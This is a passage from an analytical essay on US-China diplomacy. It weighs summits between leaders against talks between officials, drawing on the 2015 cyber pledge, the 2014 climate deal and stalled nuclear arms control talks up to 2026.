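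Foreign leaders usually have reason to want the meeting too. Malis and Smith (2020) studied American diplomatic visits from 1960 to 2013 and found that a visit with the US president greatly reduces a leader's risk of removal from office. The benefit is probably smaller for Xi, who does not have to win an election. *Cold War Tango* uses data on when American and Soviet leaders sought summits, and finds that tenure and job security mattered more to them than strategic or economic concerns. If that is right, the date of a summit depends largely on domestic politics, and the experts may run out of time before they have a text worth signing. Su thought inadequate preparation was one reason Trump's spring visit to Beijing took place a month late.

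If leaders met regularly, each meeting would matter less as a prize. It would also matter less as a deadline, because officials could promise to have the paper ready for the next one. Druckman and Wallensteen (2017), in *Summit Meetings*, point to the European Union, whose leaders meet on a published schedule and mostly in the same place, and note that the leading nuclear powers have not achieved anything so uniform.

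Disputes between agencies are probably the best reason to involve a president, because only the president outranks both the Commerce Department and the Pentagon. Putnam observes that the group with the greatest interest in an issue tends to hold the most extreme position on it. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, for example, the Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. If every agency sets the national position on its own issue, the other side is almost certain to reject the combined package.

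Putnam's main case is the 1978 Bonn economic summit. Helmut Schmidt of West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, Jimmy Carter agreed to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Takeo Fukuda of Japan agreed to new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not win the argument at home. American officials sometimes asked their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports. Schmidt pretended to be reluctant and, in Putnam's phrase, "let himself be pushed". The governments carried out almost all of the package.

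On this account, a divided government can be easier to deal with than a united one. Putnam gives an example with two possible deals, A and B. If 45 per cent of those who must approve a deal will accept only A, 45 per cent will accept only B, and 10 per cent will accept either, each deal can get 55 per cent support. If 90 per cent will accept only A, B has no chance. Similarly, an American official who privately favours telling Beijing about AI accidents may be glad if Xi asks Trump to do so.

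But the governments at Bonn were allies negotiating over growth and oil prices, which is very different from rivals negotiating over weapons. A president's decision also tends to hold only while the issue has his attention, and he cannot overrule Congress or the courts. Because presidents have little time, Su proposes that each side appoint a senior deputy whose only job is to manage the relationship. Such a deputy could settle smaller disputes if the agencies believed the president would back him.

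The remaining argument for starting with leaders is that people learn something about each other's intentions by meeting. Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, notes that theorists have tended to dismiss such meetings as "cheap talk" because leaders have incentives to hide their intentions, while diplomats insist that there is often no substitute. Hall and Yarhi-Milo, in *The Personal Touch*, argue that leaders rely heavily on personal impressions and treat them as credible signs of sincerity. Leaders' reliance on these impressions does not show that the impressions are accurate.

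Meetings between leaders have had varied results. Holmes and Wheeler (2019), in *Social bonding in diplomacy*, propose that to form a good personal bond, two people must be physically together, shut outsiders out, focus on the same thing and share a mood. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev formed such a bond over four summits between 1985 and 1988. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev did not when they met in Vienna in 1961. Kennedy said afterwards that Khrushchev had "just beat the hell out of me", and Holmes and Wheeler see strong evidence that the encounter encouraged Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba. A bond is not essential, however. Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt reached an agreement at Camp David, although Druckman and Wallensteen recall that the two came to dislike each other more there, so Jimmy Carter had to deal with them separately.

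It is hard to keep outsiders out of a modern summit, with its delegations and cameras. More importantly, a president can judge only the intentions of the leader he meets. Xi may sincerely intend to report a dangerous AI accident but never hear of it because a company has hidden it from a ministry. Officials can also learn each other's intentions by meeting, and two directors-general who meet every three months get more practice at this than two presidents who meet once a year.

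### Why officials should go first

Much of the work is technical. Before two governments can warn each other about AI incidents, someone has to decide how serious an incident must be, which records to share and who will be on duty overnight. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in Track II dialogues (unofficial talks between experts), to rate twelve possible topics for an official AI safety dialogue. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The thirteen respondents came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, so their answers are more a collection of informed opinions than a survey,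 but they do suggest that people with experience of official talks expect less from them.

Their pessimism is understandable, because technical questions often raise political ones. A government that reports an AI accident, for example, also reveals what its systems can do. Kimmel adds that the two sides may use the same words for different aims. When Chinese leaders call for "secure and controllable" AI, they may mean protecting Chinese industry and national security from foreigners as well as protecting users. Officials can still find out which disagreements are only about wording, settle those, and refer the rest to the leaders. That is worth doing, but it means technical talks will need the leaders sooner or later.

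Officials are also better placed to write the text. Two presidents meeting for an hour or two, with interpreters, will produce something vague unless others have already worked out who will do what. But vagueness can be deliberate, since it may be the only way to get both signatures. In that case, giving officials another six months will produce a longer document that leaves the same issues unresolved. A follow-up body can sometimes resolve them later, but only if the text includes them in its mandate.

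Another claim is that contact between staff outlasts leaders. *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (Keohane and Nye, 1974) describes direct dealings between parts of different governments that cabinets and chief executives do not closely guide. Such dealings thrive where officials know each other well and where departments within each government disagree. Two health agencies, for example, may agree with each other more than either does with its own finance ministry, and may help each other win the argument at home.

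Keohane and Nye expected loosely controlled dealings between officials to grow mainly among developed countries, and a Chinese official who must get every sentence cleared hardly fits their definition. Loose control may even be a disadvantage when the other side is disciplined. Keohane and Nye say that countries including Canada, Spain, Israel and Nationalist China exploited the size and diversity of the US government, and Beijing could try the same. American assistant secretaries also usually leave with the president who appointed them. Still, an official who has dealt with the same counterpart for five years knows whom to call and what a normal answer sounds like, which is useful even if someone in Beijing has cleared the answer.

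### Are low-profile talks safer?

Supporters of working-level talks usually add that obscurity protects the talks. Putnam gives one reason to agree, which is that publicity tends to rouse groups that lose little if talks fail. This shrinks the win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home, and he thinks it is partly why professional diplomats value secrecy. A meeting that no newspaper covers is also of little use as leverage. The rival view is that a government loses almost nothing by stopping such a meeting, so it will stop it first when it wants to show displeasure.

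The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because threatening to stop talks is different from stopping them. A government loses little by threatening to cancel a summit if the other side gives way, and Beijing's reported warning before the September 2026 summit fits this. A government that stops talks in protest has to accept the harm to itself. Suppose, on invented figures, that cancelling a summit brings 10 points of attention and does the government 12 points of harm. Suspending a well-known working group brings 4 points of attention and does 1 point of harm, while halting an exchange between two laboratories that nobody has heard of brings no attention and still does 1 point of harm. The government suspends the working group, because that is the only option that brings more attention than harm.

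Channels with a modest public profile are therefore the most likely to be suspended. This is a problem for the usual compromise, in which presidents announce a technical channel at a summit and hand it to their officials, because the announcement makes the channel worth suspending.

Leaders have sometimes kept meeting after China suspended talks between officials. Kerry's April 2013 visit also produced a working group on cybersecurity. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and Beijing immediately suspended the group. Xi still hosted Obama in Beijing six months later. In August 2022 China suspended climate and other talks, but Xi met Joe Biden that November. China suspended nuclear talks in July 2024, and the two presidents met in Lima four months later.

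This evidence has problems. Working groups are far more numerous than summits, so we should expect more of them to be suspended even if governments chose which talks to suspend at random. In 2014 China suspended the working group that dealt with the subject of the quarrel but left the climate working group alone, although both were at the same level and Kerry had launched them on the same trip. Summits also collapse. Khrushchev wrecked the Paris summit of May 1960 after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, while talks in Geneva on banning nuclear tests continued. However, the Soviet bloc walked out of a separate ten-nation disarmament committee the following month. Low rank alone gives talks little protection. Their subject and their usefulness to each side seem to matter at least as much.

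### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

With the cyber group suspended, the two governments had no regular channel for discussing a worsening dispute. The five officers had allegedly targeted six American organisations in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*. In the summer of 2015, American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. On 16 September, days before Xi's state visit, Obama said he was ready to take countervailing action to get China's attention.

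Beijing had already sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, to Washington as Xi's envoy. Meng and his delegation spent several days negotiating with American security officials. On 25 September, with Xi beside him, Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (White House, 2015).

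Every part of that wording left room for argument. A government could deny knowing about a hacker or meaning to help a company. The wording still allowed a government to steal a fighter aircraft's design for its air force, and to carry out ordinary spying, such as the theft of American government personnel files discovered earlier that year. Instead of signing one document, the two governments published parallel accounts. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) began with cooperation in Afghanistan, while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) began with Xi's "new model" of relations between major countries.

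The governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, though only as their own laws allowed, according to *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump. They created a ministerial dialogue to meet twice a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* describes its task as reviewing the "timeliness and quality" of those answers. The dialogue had no stated duty to judge whether either government was stealing trade secrets, so no one was assigned to check the central promise. Supporters of working-level drafting worry about this kind of gap.

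The two governments held the dialogue in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. Meanwhile, intrusions seemed to fall. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China, and counted about 60 successful break-ins in February 2013 but fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it found, and the remaining hackers appeared to be more careful. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported that Chinese hackers tried to enter an American company's network the day after the pledge was announced.

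By 2018 American officials were saying the pledge had failed. In November of that year, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the pledge's bounds. In December, prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. People who accept them still disagree about why the pledge failed.

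Kimmel calls the pledge unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Another explanation is that China lost an incentive to comply. SBS's *US, China vow not to engage in economic cyberespionage* credited the threat of sanctions at the time for China's agreement, but once Trump began imposing tariffs in 2018 for many reasons, Beijing could no longer expect restraint in hacking to spare it from punishment. A third possibility is that China had restrained its hacking less than people thought. Xi reorganised the armed forces at the end of 2015 and was already cracking down on corruption, which may have disrupted officers who hacked for private profit. The hacking then passed to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were harder to catch.

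The follow-up also lapsed. The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and never again. The lapse may have weakened the pledge, or the two governments may have stopped meeting because the pledge was already failing; the timing is consistent with both explanations.

The case does show that leaders can restart talks between officials. For sixteen months after Beijing suspended the cyber group, officials had no regular way to discuss commercial hacking, and Xi's visit gave them one. EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* judged that the agreements introduced no new policy but created an "umbrella" for practical steps. However, Obama was also threatening sanctions. If Xi's negotiators came to Washington mainly to avoid them, a foreign minister's visit might have worked as well.

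### The 2014 climate announcement

The climate working group ran more smoothly. Todd Stern, the US climate envoy, and Xie Zhenhua, a vice-chairman of China's economic planning commission, led it. Their staff began with projects on which neither government had much to lose, such as cleaner lorries, electricity grids and measuring emissions. In June 2013 Obama and Xi agreed to work together to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used mainly in cooling. In February 2014 the two governments agreed to share information about their plans for limiting emissions after 2020, on which a world climate agreement would depend.

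Obama then wrote to Xi proposing that they announce their targets together. Officials negotiated for about nine months, mostly in secret, and finished shortly before Obama's state visit to Beijing on 10–12 November 2014 (White House, *FACT SHEET*, 2014). The presidents announced that the United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak by around 2030 and planned to get about 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030.

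Unlike the cyber pledge, this was a single joint text with numbers and dates, so outsiders could check the results. It also addressed an old dispute. China had long insisted that rich countries bore more responsibility for climate change, while the United States refused to accept a permanent division between rich and poor countries. The drafters kept the established phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" and added "in light of different national circumstances", which allowed a country's duties to change as it grew richer. Nearly two hundred countries adopted the same formula in the Paris Agreement a year later. Officials probably devised this wording rather than the presidents, but they might not have had permission to offer it without the letter.

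The United States and China formally joined the Paris Agreement together in September 2016, and it took effect that November. The American commitment was already in trouble by then, because Obama had relied on his existing legal powers, knowing the Senate would not have passed a climate treaty, and in February 2016 the Supreme Court had blocked his main rule on power stations. Trump announced in 2017 that he would leave the agreement. American emissions in 2024 were only about a fifth below their 2005 level. To Beijing, this must have looked much like Putnam's involuntary defection, when the court blocked the rule, followed by voluntary defection, when Trump announced the withdrawal.

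Amanda Hsiao of Eurasia Group, writing in the National Committee's collection about the 2026 truce, warned that a détente driven by leaders can end at a leader's whim. The climate working group stopped functioning after Trump took office, which shows that preparation by officials does not remove that danger. The relationship between Kerry and Xie, who had known each other for years, did survive. When Biden appointed Kerry as his climate envoy in 2021, Beijing brought Xie back as his counterpart, and the two produced a joint statement within three months of Biden's inauguration. But by then they were senior figures whom their presidents trusted, not working-level officials, and their relationship was useful only once the United States had a new president.

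### What two cases cannot prove

People remember both cases because they ended in a presidential announcement. A list of famous announcements would leave out any agreements that officials prepared just as well without a summit to finish them, and any talks that presidents ordered but that went nowhere. Both cases also involve the same two presidents within eleven months. Leaders, envoys and officials all took part in each case, so we cannot tell what would have happened without one of these groups.

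Their outcomes have other explanations too. China had its own reasons to burn less coal in 2014, since smog in its cities had become a political problem, and it made the cyber pledge under threat of sanctions. Neither agreement required a government to show a rival its weapons or its most advanced technology. The climate announcement lasted better on paper than the cyber pledge, but the two differed in subject, wording and how easily others could check them, as well as in how long officials had worked on them.

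Larger samples provide slightly better evidence. Druckman and Wallensteen collected 103 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014, and concluded that the meetings were responses to conflicts but did not help manage them. Simon (2012), in *The political and economic consequences of the summit diplomatic activity*, covered more than 2,000 summits attended by US presidents and found a small positive effect on relations with the other country. The results may differ because most of Simon's summits were with friendlier governments.

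Druckman and Wallensteen study the more relevant pair of countries for planning talks on nuclear or AI risk, but the result they study, war, is less relevant, because a summit could fail to stop a war in Afghanistan and still produce a useful hotline. They also count the three-day Tehran conference in 1943 and a ten-minute conversation between Obama and Putin in 2014 as one meeting each. Neither dataset compares summits with the working-level talks that might have replaced them, which is the comparison a government would need to decide where to start.

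## Preconditions: why nuclear arms control talks have stalled

Both officials and presidents have started nuclear talks between the United States and China, but neither approach has led far. In the mid-1990s, scientists from the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began meeting colleagues from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. They avoided weapon design and worked on how to verify a test ban and how to guard and account for nuclear material. In July 1998 they demonstrated ways to safeguard nuclear material at an institute outside Beijing. Less than a year later, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that China had stolen American warhead designs and had used scientific exchanges as one way to gather secrets. China denied it. The exchanges did not recover, because laboratory directors could not easily defend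 inviting Chinese weapons scientists after the report.

In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, killing three people. Washington said it was a mistake. Beijing suspended official arms control consultations, which resumed in 2000.

In Beijing in June 1998, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that they would not target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other's countries. China had wanted a mutual pledge of no first use, meaning that neither country would use nuclear weapons unless the other already had. The United States refused because it reserves the option of using them first to defend its allies. The targeting pledge constrained neither military much, since a crew can give a missile a new target within minutes and no outsider can check where it is aimed. Neither government has withdrawn the pledge, probably because they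 can keep it without meeting, sharing data or admitting visitors.

### One round in Washington

By the autumn of 2023 the two governments had gone nearly five years without a bilateral meeting on arms control. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said in June that the United States was ready to engage China "without preconditions" (Kuramitsu, 2023, *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*). On 6 November Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, met Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's director-general for arms control, in Washington.

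Their governments described the meeting differently. The State Department said it had pressed for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for practical steps to reduce risks, including in outer space. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023), listed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cooperation among the five recognised nuclear powers, nuclear security, export controls, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, outer space and "regular arms control". The ministry did not mention China's arsenal, but it asked both countries to respect each other's "sovereignty, security and development interests", a phrase broad enough to cover Taiwan and chips. A senior American official told Reuters the next day that the Chinese side had said nothing new about its forces or possible changes to its doctrine.

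The American delegation had proposed three risk reduction measures, according to Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. The two countries would notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline, and agree on ways to keep their space activities from interfering with each other.

Beijing had its own proposal, on no first use of nuclear weapons. Bonnie Jenkins, the undersecretary of state for arms control, told senators in May 2024 that she knew of it but that other agencies would have to consider it. She also questioned how a no-first-use policy fitted with China's build-up. On the public record, neither government gave the other a substantive answer. But Beijing could have accepted the hotline far more easily than Washington could have promised no first use, because a hotline needs some equipment and staff, while the promise would change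 what Washington has told Japan and South Korea for decades about how it would defend them.

These talks had what both camps in the previous section recommend. Officials had met and exchanged views, and nine days later Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. According to the White House readout, the two leaders agreed to continue working-level consultations on arms control. No second round followed. On 15 May 2024 Jenkins testified that China had declined another meeting and had given no substantive response to the three proposals. Chinese and American officials had met in Geneva the day before to discuss AI, so Beijing was not refusing all official talks.

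### The July 2024 announcement

China publicly blamed US arms sales to Taiwan for its decision to "hold off discussion" of a new round of arms control consultations. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024), Lin said the United States had continued the sales despite repeated Chinese protests, and that this had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations. He said China was still willing to communicate about arms control, but that Washington "must respect China's core interests and create necessary conditions for dialogue and exchange".

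The question came from China News Service, a state agency, and mentioned American complaints about China's silence, so Lin was probably delivering a prepared reply. Reporters at the same press conference asked about new American visa restrictions on Chinese officials and possible further limits on the chip trade. Lin announced matching visa restrictions and denounced the chip measures, but did not connect either dispute to nuclear talks. Beijing has no matching response to arms sales. It can sanction American arms manufacturers, but they sell little in China. That may be part of the reason it used the nuclear talks instead.

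The State Department replied that China's decision "undermines strategic stability" and increases the risk of an arms race. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists just over $1 billion in arms sales that Washington had approved since the November meeting: $300 million of military electronics and support in December, $75 million more in February, $300 million of F-16 parts on 5 June, and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions on 18 June. Biden had also signed a law in April providing $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan.

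The halt gave Beijing no visible leverage. Washington approved another $2 billion of arms for Taiwan that October and about $11 billion in December 2025. American officials had learned nothing new from the only round of talks, so they had little to lose from the halt and little reason to limit arms sales to reverse it. Because the talks had so little value, stopping them was also easy for Beijing.

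### Which conditions concern nuclear weapons

Chinese officials have given several reasons for refusing nuclear talks, some of which concern nuclear weapons. Beijing wants deep American and Russian cuts before it accepts limits, and it presses other nuclear powers to promise no first use. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, an analysis from a Polish defence website, reports that Beijing also wants the United States to give up missile defences. Negotiators could discuss all of these demands within a nuclear agreement, and each affects how many weapons China thinks it needs. China's demand for an end to American arms sales to Taiwan concerns a separate grievance, and different officials would have to agree to it.

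The demand for respect for "core interests" is broader still. A 2011 Chinese government policy paper defined these as sovereignty, national security, territorial integrity, national reunification, China's political system and social stability, and the basic safeguards for economic development. A sanction, a speech about human rights or a chip control could count as disrespecting one of them. Compliance is also harder to measure than the number of warheads Washington has dismantled, because only Beijing can say whether its core interests have received enough respect.

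The choice of reason has followed a pattern:

| Date | Who spoke | Talks in question | Condition or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Lin Jian, foreign ministry | Consultations with Washington | Arms sales to Taiwan; respect for core interests |
| September 2026 | Xi, according to a US official | Three-way agreement | US and Russian arsenals are larger |
| 15 October 2026 | Chinese embassy in Washington | Consultations with Washington | Respect for China's key interests |
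| 16 October 2026 | Mao Ning, foreign ministry | "Denuclearisation" talks with Russia and the US | US must first meet its special responsibility to disarm |

Three weeks after Xi's state visit, the Chinese embassy in the United States said at a press briefing that China was open to arms control consultations, but that the United States had to create the conditions for resuming them (Sputnik, *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件*, 2026). The next day, Mao answered a question about Trump's claim to be holding denuclearisation talks with Moscow and Beijing (CRI, the Korean-language service of China's state radio, *외교부 "미국은 핵 군축에 관한 특별 우선 책임 우선 이행해야"*, 2026).

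The two statements seem inconsistent unless Beijing has one condition for holding talks and another for accepting limits. It brings up Taiwan and core interests when the subject is a meeting with American officials, and the size of the American and Russian arsenals when the subject is a ceiling on warheads. The size gap is a serious argument against equal cuts but not against a hotline, which would be just as useful to a country with 600 warheads as to one with 3,700. Beijing therefore needed a different reason to refuse the three proposals of November 2023.

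It is unclear how deep the American cuts would have to be. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that on the morning of the Shenzhen summit Trump told Fox News he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons. He said the Chinese response was "okay, we'll [stop], but will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" No Chinese official seems to have confirmed the figure, and Trump is often imprecise with numbers. If he reported it accurately, Beijing was asking for less than parity, since a cut of 2,000 would leave the American stockpile at 1,700 warheads, nearly three times China's total. If retired warheads counted, the United States could make two thirds of the cut by dismantling the 1,342 it has already taken out of service.

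It would also mean that Beijing was offering an exchange. A precondition requires Washington to cut its arsenal before talks begin, whereas "we will stop if you cut" is an opening offer that the two sides could write into an agreement with dates and inspections.

### The demand for three-way talks

Washington's own demand is for three-way arms control talks with China and Russia. The White House said that Trump had advocated them during Xi's visit in September 2026, and Sputnik quotes Marco Rubio as saying that real arms control in the twenty-first century is impossible without taking China into account. Beijing regards the demand as an attempt to draw it into limits designed for much larger arsenals.

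The American demand concerns who should take part in nuclear talks. It is not linkage in the sense used here, because Washington is not asking Beijing for a concession on another issue. Rubio also has a substantive reason for the demand. The United States has to deter Russia and China at the same time, so the number of weapons it wants depends on both. China can answer that its own requirements depend on the American arsenal and missile defences, and hardly at all on Russia's.

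The choice of parties could still become a precondition if Washington refused to meet Chinese officials without Russians present, which it did not do in 2026. Washington's demand that China take part has affected Moscow more. In 2020 the first Trump administration for a time made an extension of New START depend on Chinese participation, and its envoy put Chinese flags beside empty chairs before meeting the Russians in Vienna. Biden extended the treaty the following year. Before it expired in 2026, Vladimir Putin offered to keep respecting its central limits while negotiators worked on a replacement. Trump rejected the offer, according to Portal Obronny, and the limits lapsed. To the extent that he did so to bring in China, he made an agreement with Russia depend on China's conduct, which carries much the same danger as linkage.

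Three-way talks could also be interrupted by more disputes. The US and Russia held three strategic stability meetings under Biden, but Washington broke off the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. If China had been part of that dialogue, it would have lost the channel over a war it was not fighting in. Russia would likewise have to wait whenever Beijing halted three-way talks to protest about Taiwan.

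A three-way limit might be easier for Beijing to accept than its public position suggests. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who notes that China would be unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. China could promise to stay within that limit without giving up any weapons it now has, and the United States would not have to make cuts first. But nobody could verify the promise unless Beijing accepted the openness it now refuses.

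### Is Taiwan a pretext?

American officials have long suspected that Beijing's stated reasons for not holding nuclear talks are excuses, and that it wants to avoid scrutiny while its arsenal grows. If they are right, a concession on Taiwan would do very little to restart talks.

The timing gives their suspicion some support. Beijing had declined a second meeting at least two months before Lin mentioned Taiwan, and The Diplomat's *china us nuclear arms control talks a much needed first step* (2023) noted that China had dismissed arms control talks for some time, saying its arsenal was too small. But Washington had already approved two arms packages for Taiwan when Jenkins testified, and Chinese diplomats may have complained about them privately long before Lin did so in public.

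If arms sales to Taiwan were the main obstacle, we would expect Beijing to be less willing to talk after a sale and more willing when one was held back, but roughly the opposite has happened. In August 2023 the Biden administration offered Taiwan military financing under a programme that normally serves sovereign states, and Sun still came to Washington in November. The $11 billion package of December 2025 was among the largest Washington had ever approved for Taiwan, yet two months later American officials were preparing to meet a Chinese delegation in Geneva. Trump then left a further $14 billion package unsigned through November 2026, but in October the embassy still said that the conditions for consultations did not exist. Beijing might reply that a package Trump openly calls a bargaining chip is a threat rather than a concession, and that side meetings in Geneva were not consultations.

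Beijing's refusal to commit to giving notice of missile launches is better explained by a wish to keep that promise in reserve, for use over Taiwan or another issue, than by a wish for secrecy. A notice typically gives the type of missile, the period in which it will fly, the launch area and the direction, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*. That reveals little about where China keeps its weapons. China already has a notification agreement with Russia. It also voluntarily notified the United States and other countries of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. The 2024 test took place in September, two months after Lin's announcement. Beijing was therefore willing to do what the Americans had asked, at least when a missile was about to cross an ocean where they had many ships, but not to promise to do it every time.

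Secrecy explains why China refuses to exchange data on warheads or admit inspectors. Portal Obronny attributes this secrecy to Chinese doctrine. A country that promises not to use nuclear weapons first needs enough of them to survive an attack, and a country with a fairly small force protects it largely by hiding it. Data that would reassure American diplomats would also help the American military target Chinese weapons. On this view, no offer on Taiwan would persuade Beijing to open its arsenal to inspection. Completing its present build-up would not change its position either, as long as its force remained much smaller than the American one. If Beijing is instead only playing for time, it should become more willing to discuss limits once it has the force it wants.

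If Washington announced a lasting halt to arms sales to Taiwan, Beijing's response would help distinguish between these explanations better than anything so far. If Beijing then resumed consultations and accepted a hotline but still refused to share data, Taiwan would have been a real obstacle to the talks and secrecy a separate obstacle to limits. If Beijing raised a new objection instead, Taiwan was probably a pretext. Washington is unlikely to halt sales, since Taiwan would lose its main supplier of weapons. Chinese internal documents from 2024 would also help, but they may not become available for decades.

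The November 2023 meeting is the best available guide to what Washington would get for satisfying Beijing's condition on Taiwan. Beijing attended without requiring anything on Taiwan in advance, as far as is known, and its officials revealed nothing. Satisfying the condition might therefore lead to a second meeting much like the first.

### Side meetings in 2026

Beijing's demand for prior cuts became harder to meet when New START expired in February 2026, three years after Putin suspended Russia's participation. The United States was then free to return some of its 1,930 stored warheads to its missiles. In the same week, Thomas DiNanno, Jenkins's successor as undersecretary, accused China of secretly testing nuclear weapons, according to Interfax's *WSJ узнала о тайных консультациях США и КНР*. The main charge was that China had set off an explosion equivalent to 10 tons of TNT in June 2020.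 China's disarmament ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, denied it outright.

An explosion of that size would break the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans any test that produces a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, however small. But the treaty has never entered into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it, and until it does, no state can demand an on-site inspection. According to Kommersant, the international monitoring network can reliably detect an explosion of about 500 tons, fifty times the size of the alleged one. Washington has not published evidence that would let outsiders determine whether the explosion happened, and Beijing cannot easily prove that it didn't.

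The accusation did not end contact, and it gave the two sides something to discuss. Later in February, an American delegation in Geneva met the Russians and was due to meet the Chinese the next day. A senior State Department official described the subject as a possible multilateral arms control treaty (Newsmax, 2026, carrying a Reuters report). Shen had said earlier that month that China would not join negotiations with Moscow and Washington "at this stage".

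The Wall Street Journal reported on 24 September, while Xi was in the United States, that officials from the two countries had held further conversations on the sidelines of international meetings in New York and Casablanca. The Americans pressed the Chinese about testing at Lop Nur, China's test site, and proposed radiation and seismic sensors to detect future tests. They also asked again for notice of missile launches, which Stewart had proposed nearly three years earlier. GZH, a Brazilian newspaper, reported that the State Department had renewed its public call for talks after China launched a nuclear-capable missile into the Pacific.

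The five recognised nuclear powers met in New York in the week of 5 October. France, in the chair, had proposed an agenda that included reducing strategic risks, ending production of material for weapons and bringing the test ban into force. None of the five has said publicly what happened. On 8 October, during the same UN session, Christopher Yeaw, now the assistant secretary, repeated the charge against China at a public event that several diplomats called "confrontational", according to the Arms Control Association. His delegation had advertised the event by calling the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". That was hard to reconcile with a proposal the United States, Britain and France had made in May for the five to discuss ways of detecting tests of any size, since China would be agreeing to closer monitoring of a ban that its accuser had just called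 an illusion. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reported that Sun Xiaobo, still director-general three years after his trip to Washington, called for stronger multilateral arms control at the United Nations the same day.

Two days before Yeaw's event, CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was seeking exchanges of visits to nuclear facilities. *SUA și China discută vizite reciproce la instalații nucleare*, the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's version of the CNN story, describes the discussions as informal and preliminary. They were about visits to the US Energy Department's national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and Washington was also open to visits to test sites. Trump and Xi had not discussed the idea in September. Chinese officials denied on 9 October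 that they had proposed the visits, but they are not reported to have denied discussing them.

Laboratory visits would revive something like the exchanges of the 1990s. American scientists would learn almost nothing from them about what happened at Lop Nur in 2020, but they would get to know their Chinese counterparts and could work with them on monitoring methods. Instruments at the test sites would be more useful. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later the two countries ratified a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Paul Dean, who used to lead American arms control work at the State Department, told CNN that reciprocal visits would be an extremely valuable confidence-building measure, though he advised the administration to be wary. Any Chinese delegation at Los Alamos would also revive the fears of spying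 that ended the earlier exchanges, and Congress would quickly hear of it.

A December 2026 Arms Control Association article says the two countries last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023. The article also mentions the quiet meetings about testing, so it evidently does not count them as arms control talks. The 2023 meeting was a dedicated bilateral consultation between the heads of two departments, and both governments published accounts of it. In 2026 officials talked on the margins of other meetings, published nothing, and discussed risk reduction and verification without negotiating limits, according to a summary of the Wall Street Journal report by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва. The State Department official who spoke of a treaty in February was describing an American hope more than an agreed agenda.

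The embassy evidently made the same distinction in October, when it spoke of creating conditions for "resuming" consultations that American officials might have thought were already under way. Beijing can therefore say that its precondition still stands while its officials go on talking. This has kept a channel open through a large arms sale to Taiwan and an accusation of cheating. But informal talks leave no agreed record of what anyone said, and the Chinese side could disown the idea of site visits within three days of its reaching the press.

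### The Shenzhen statement

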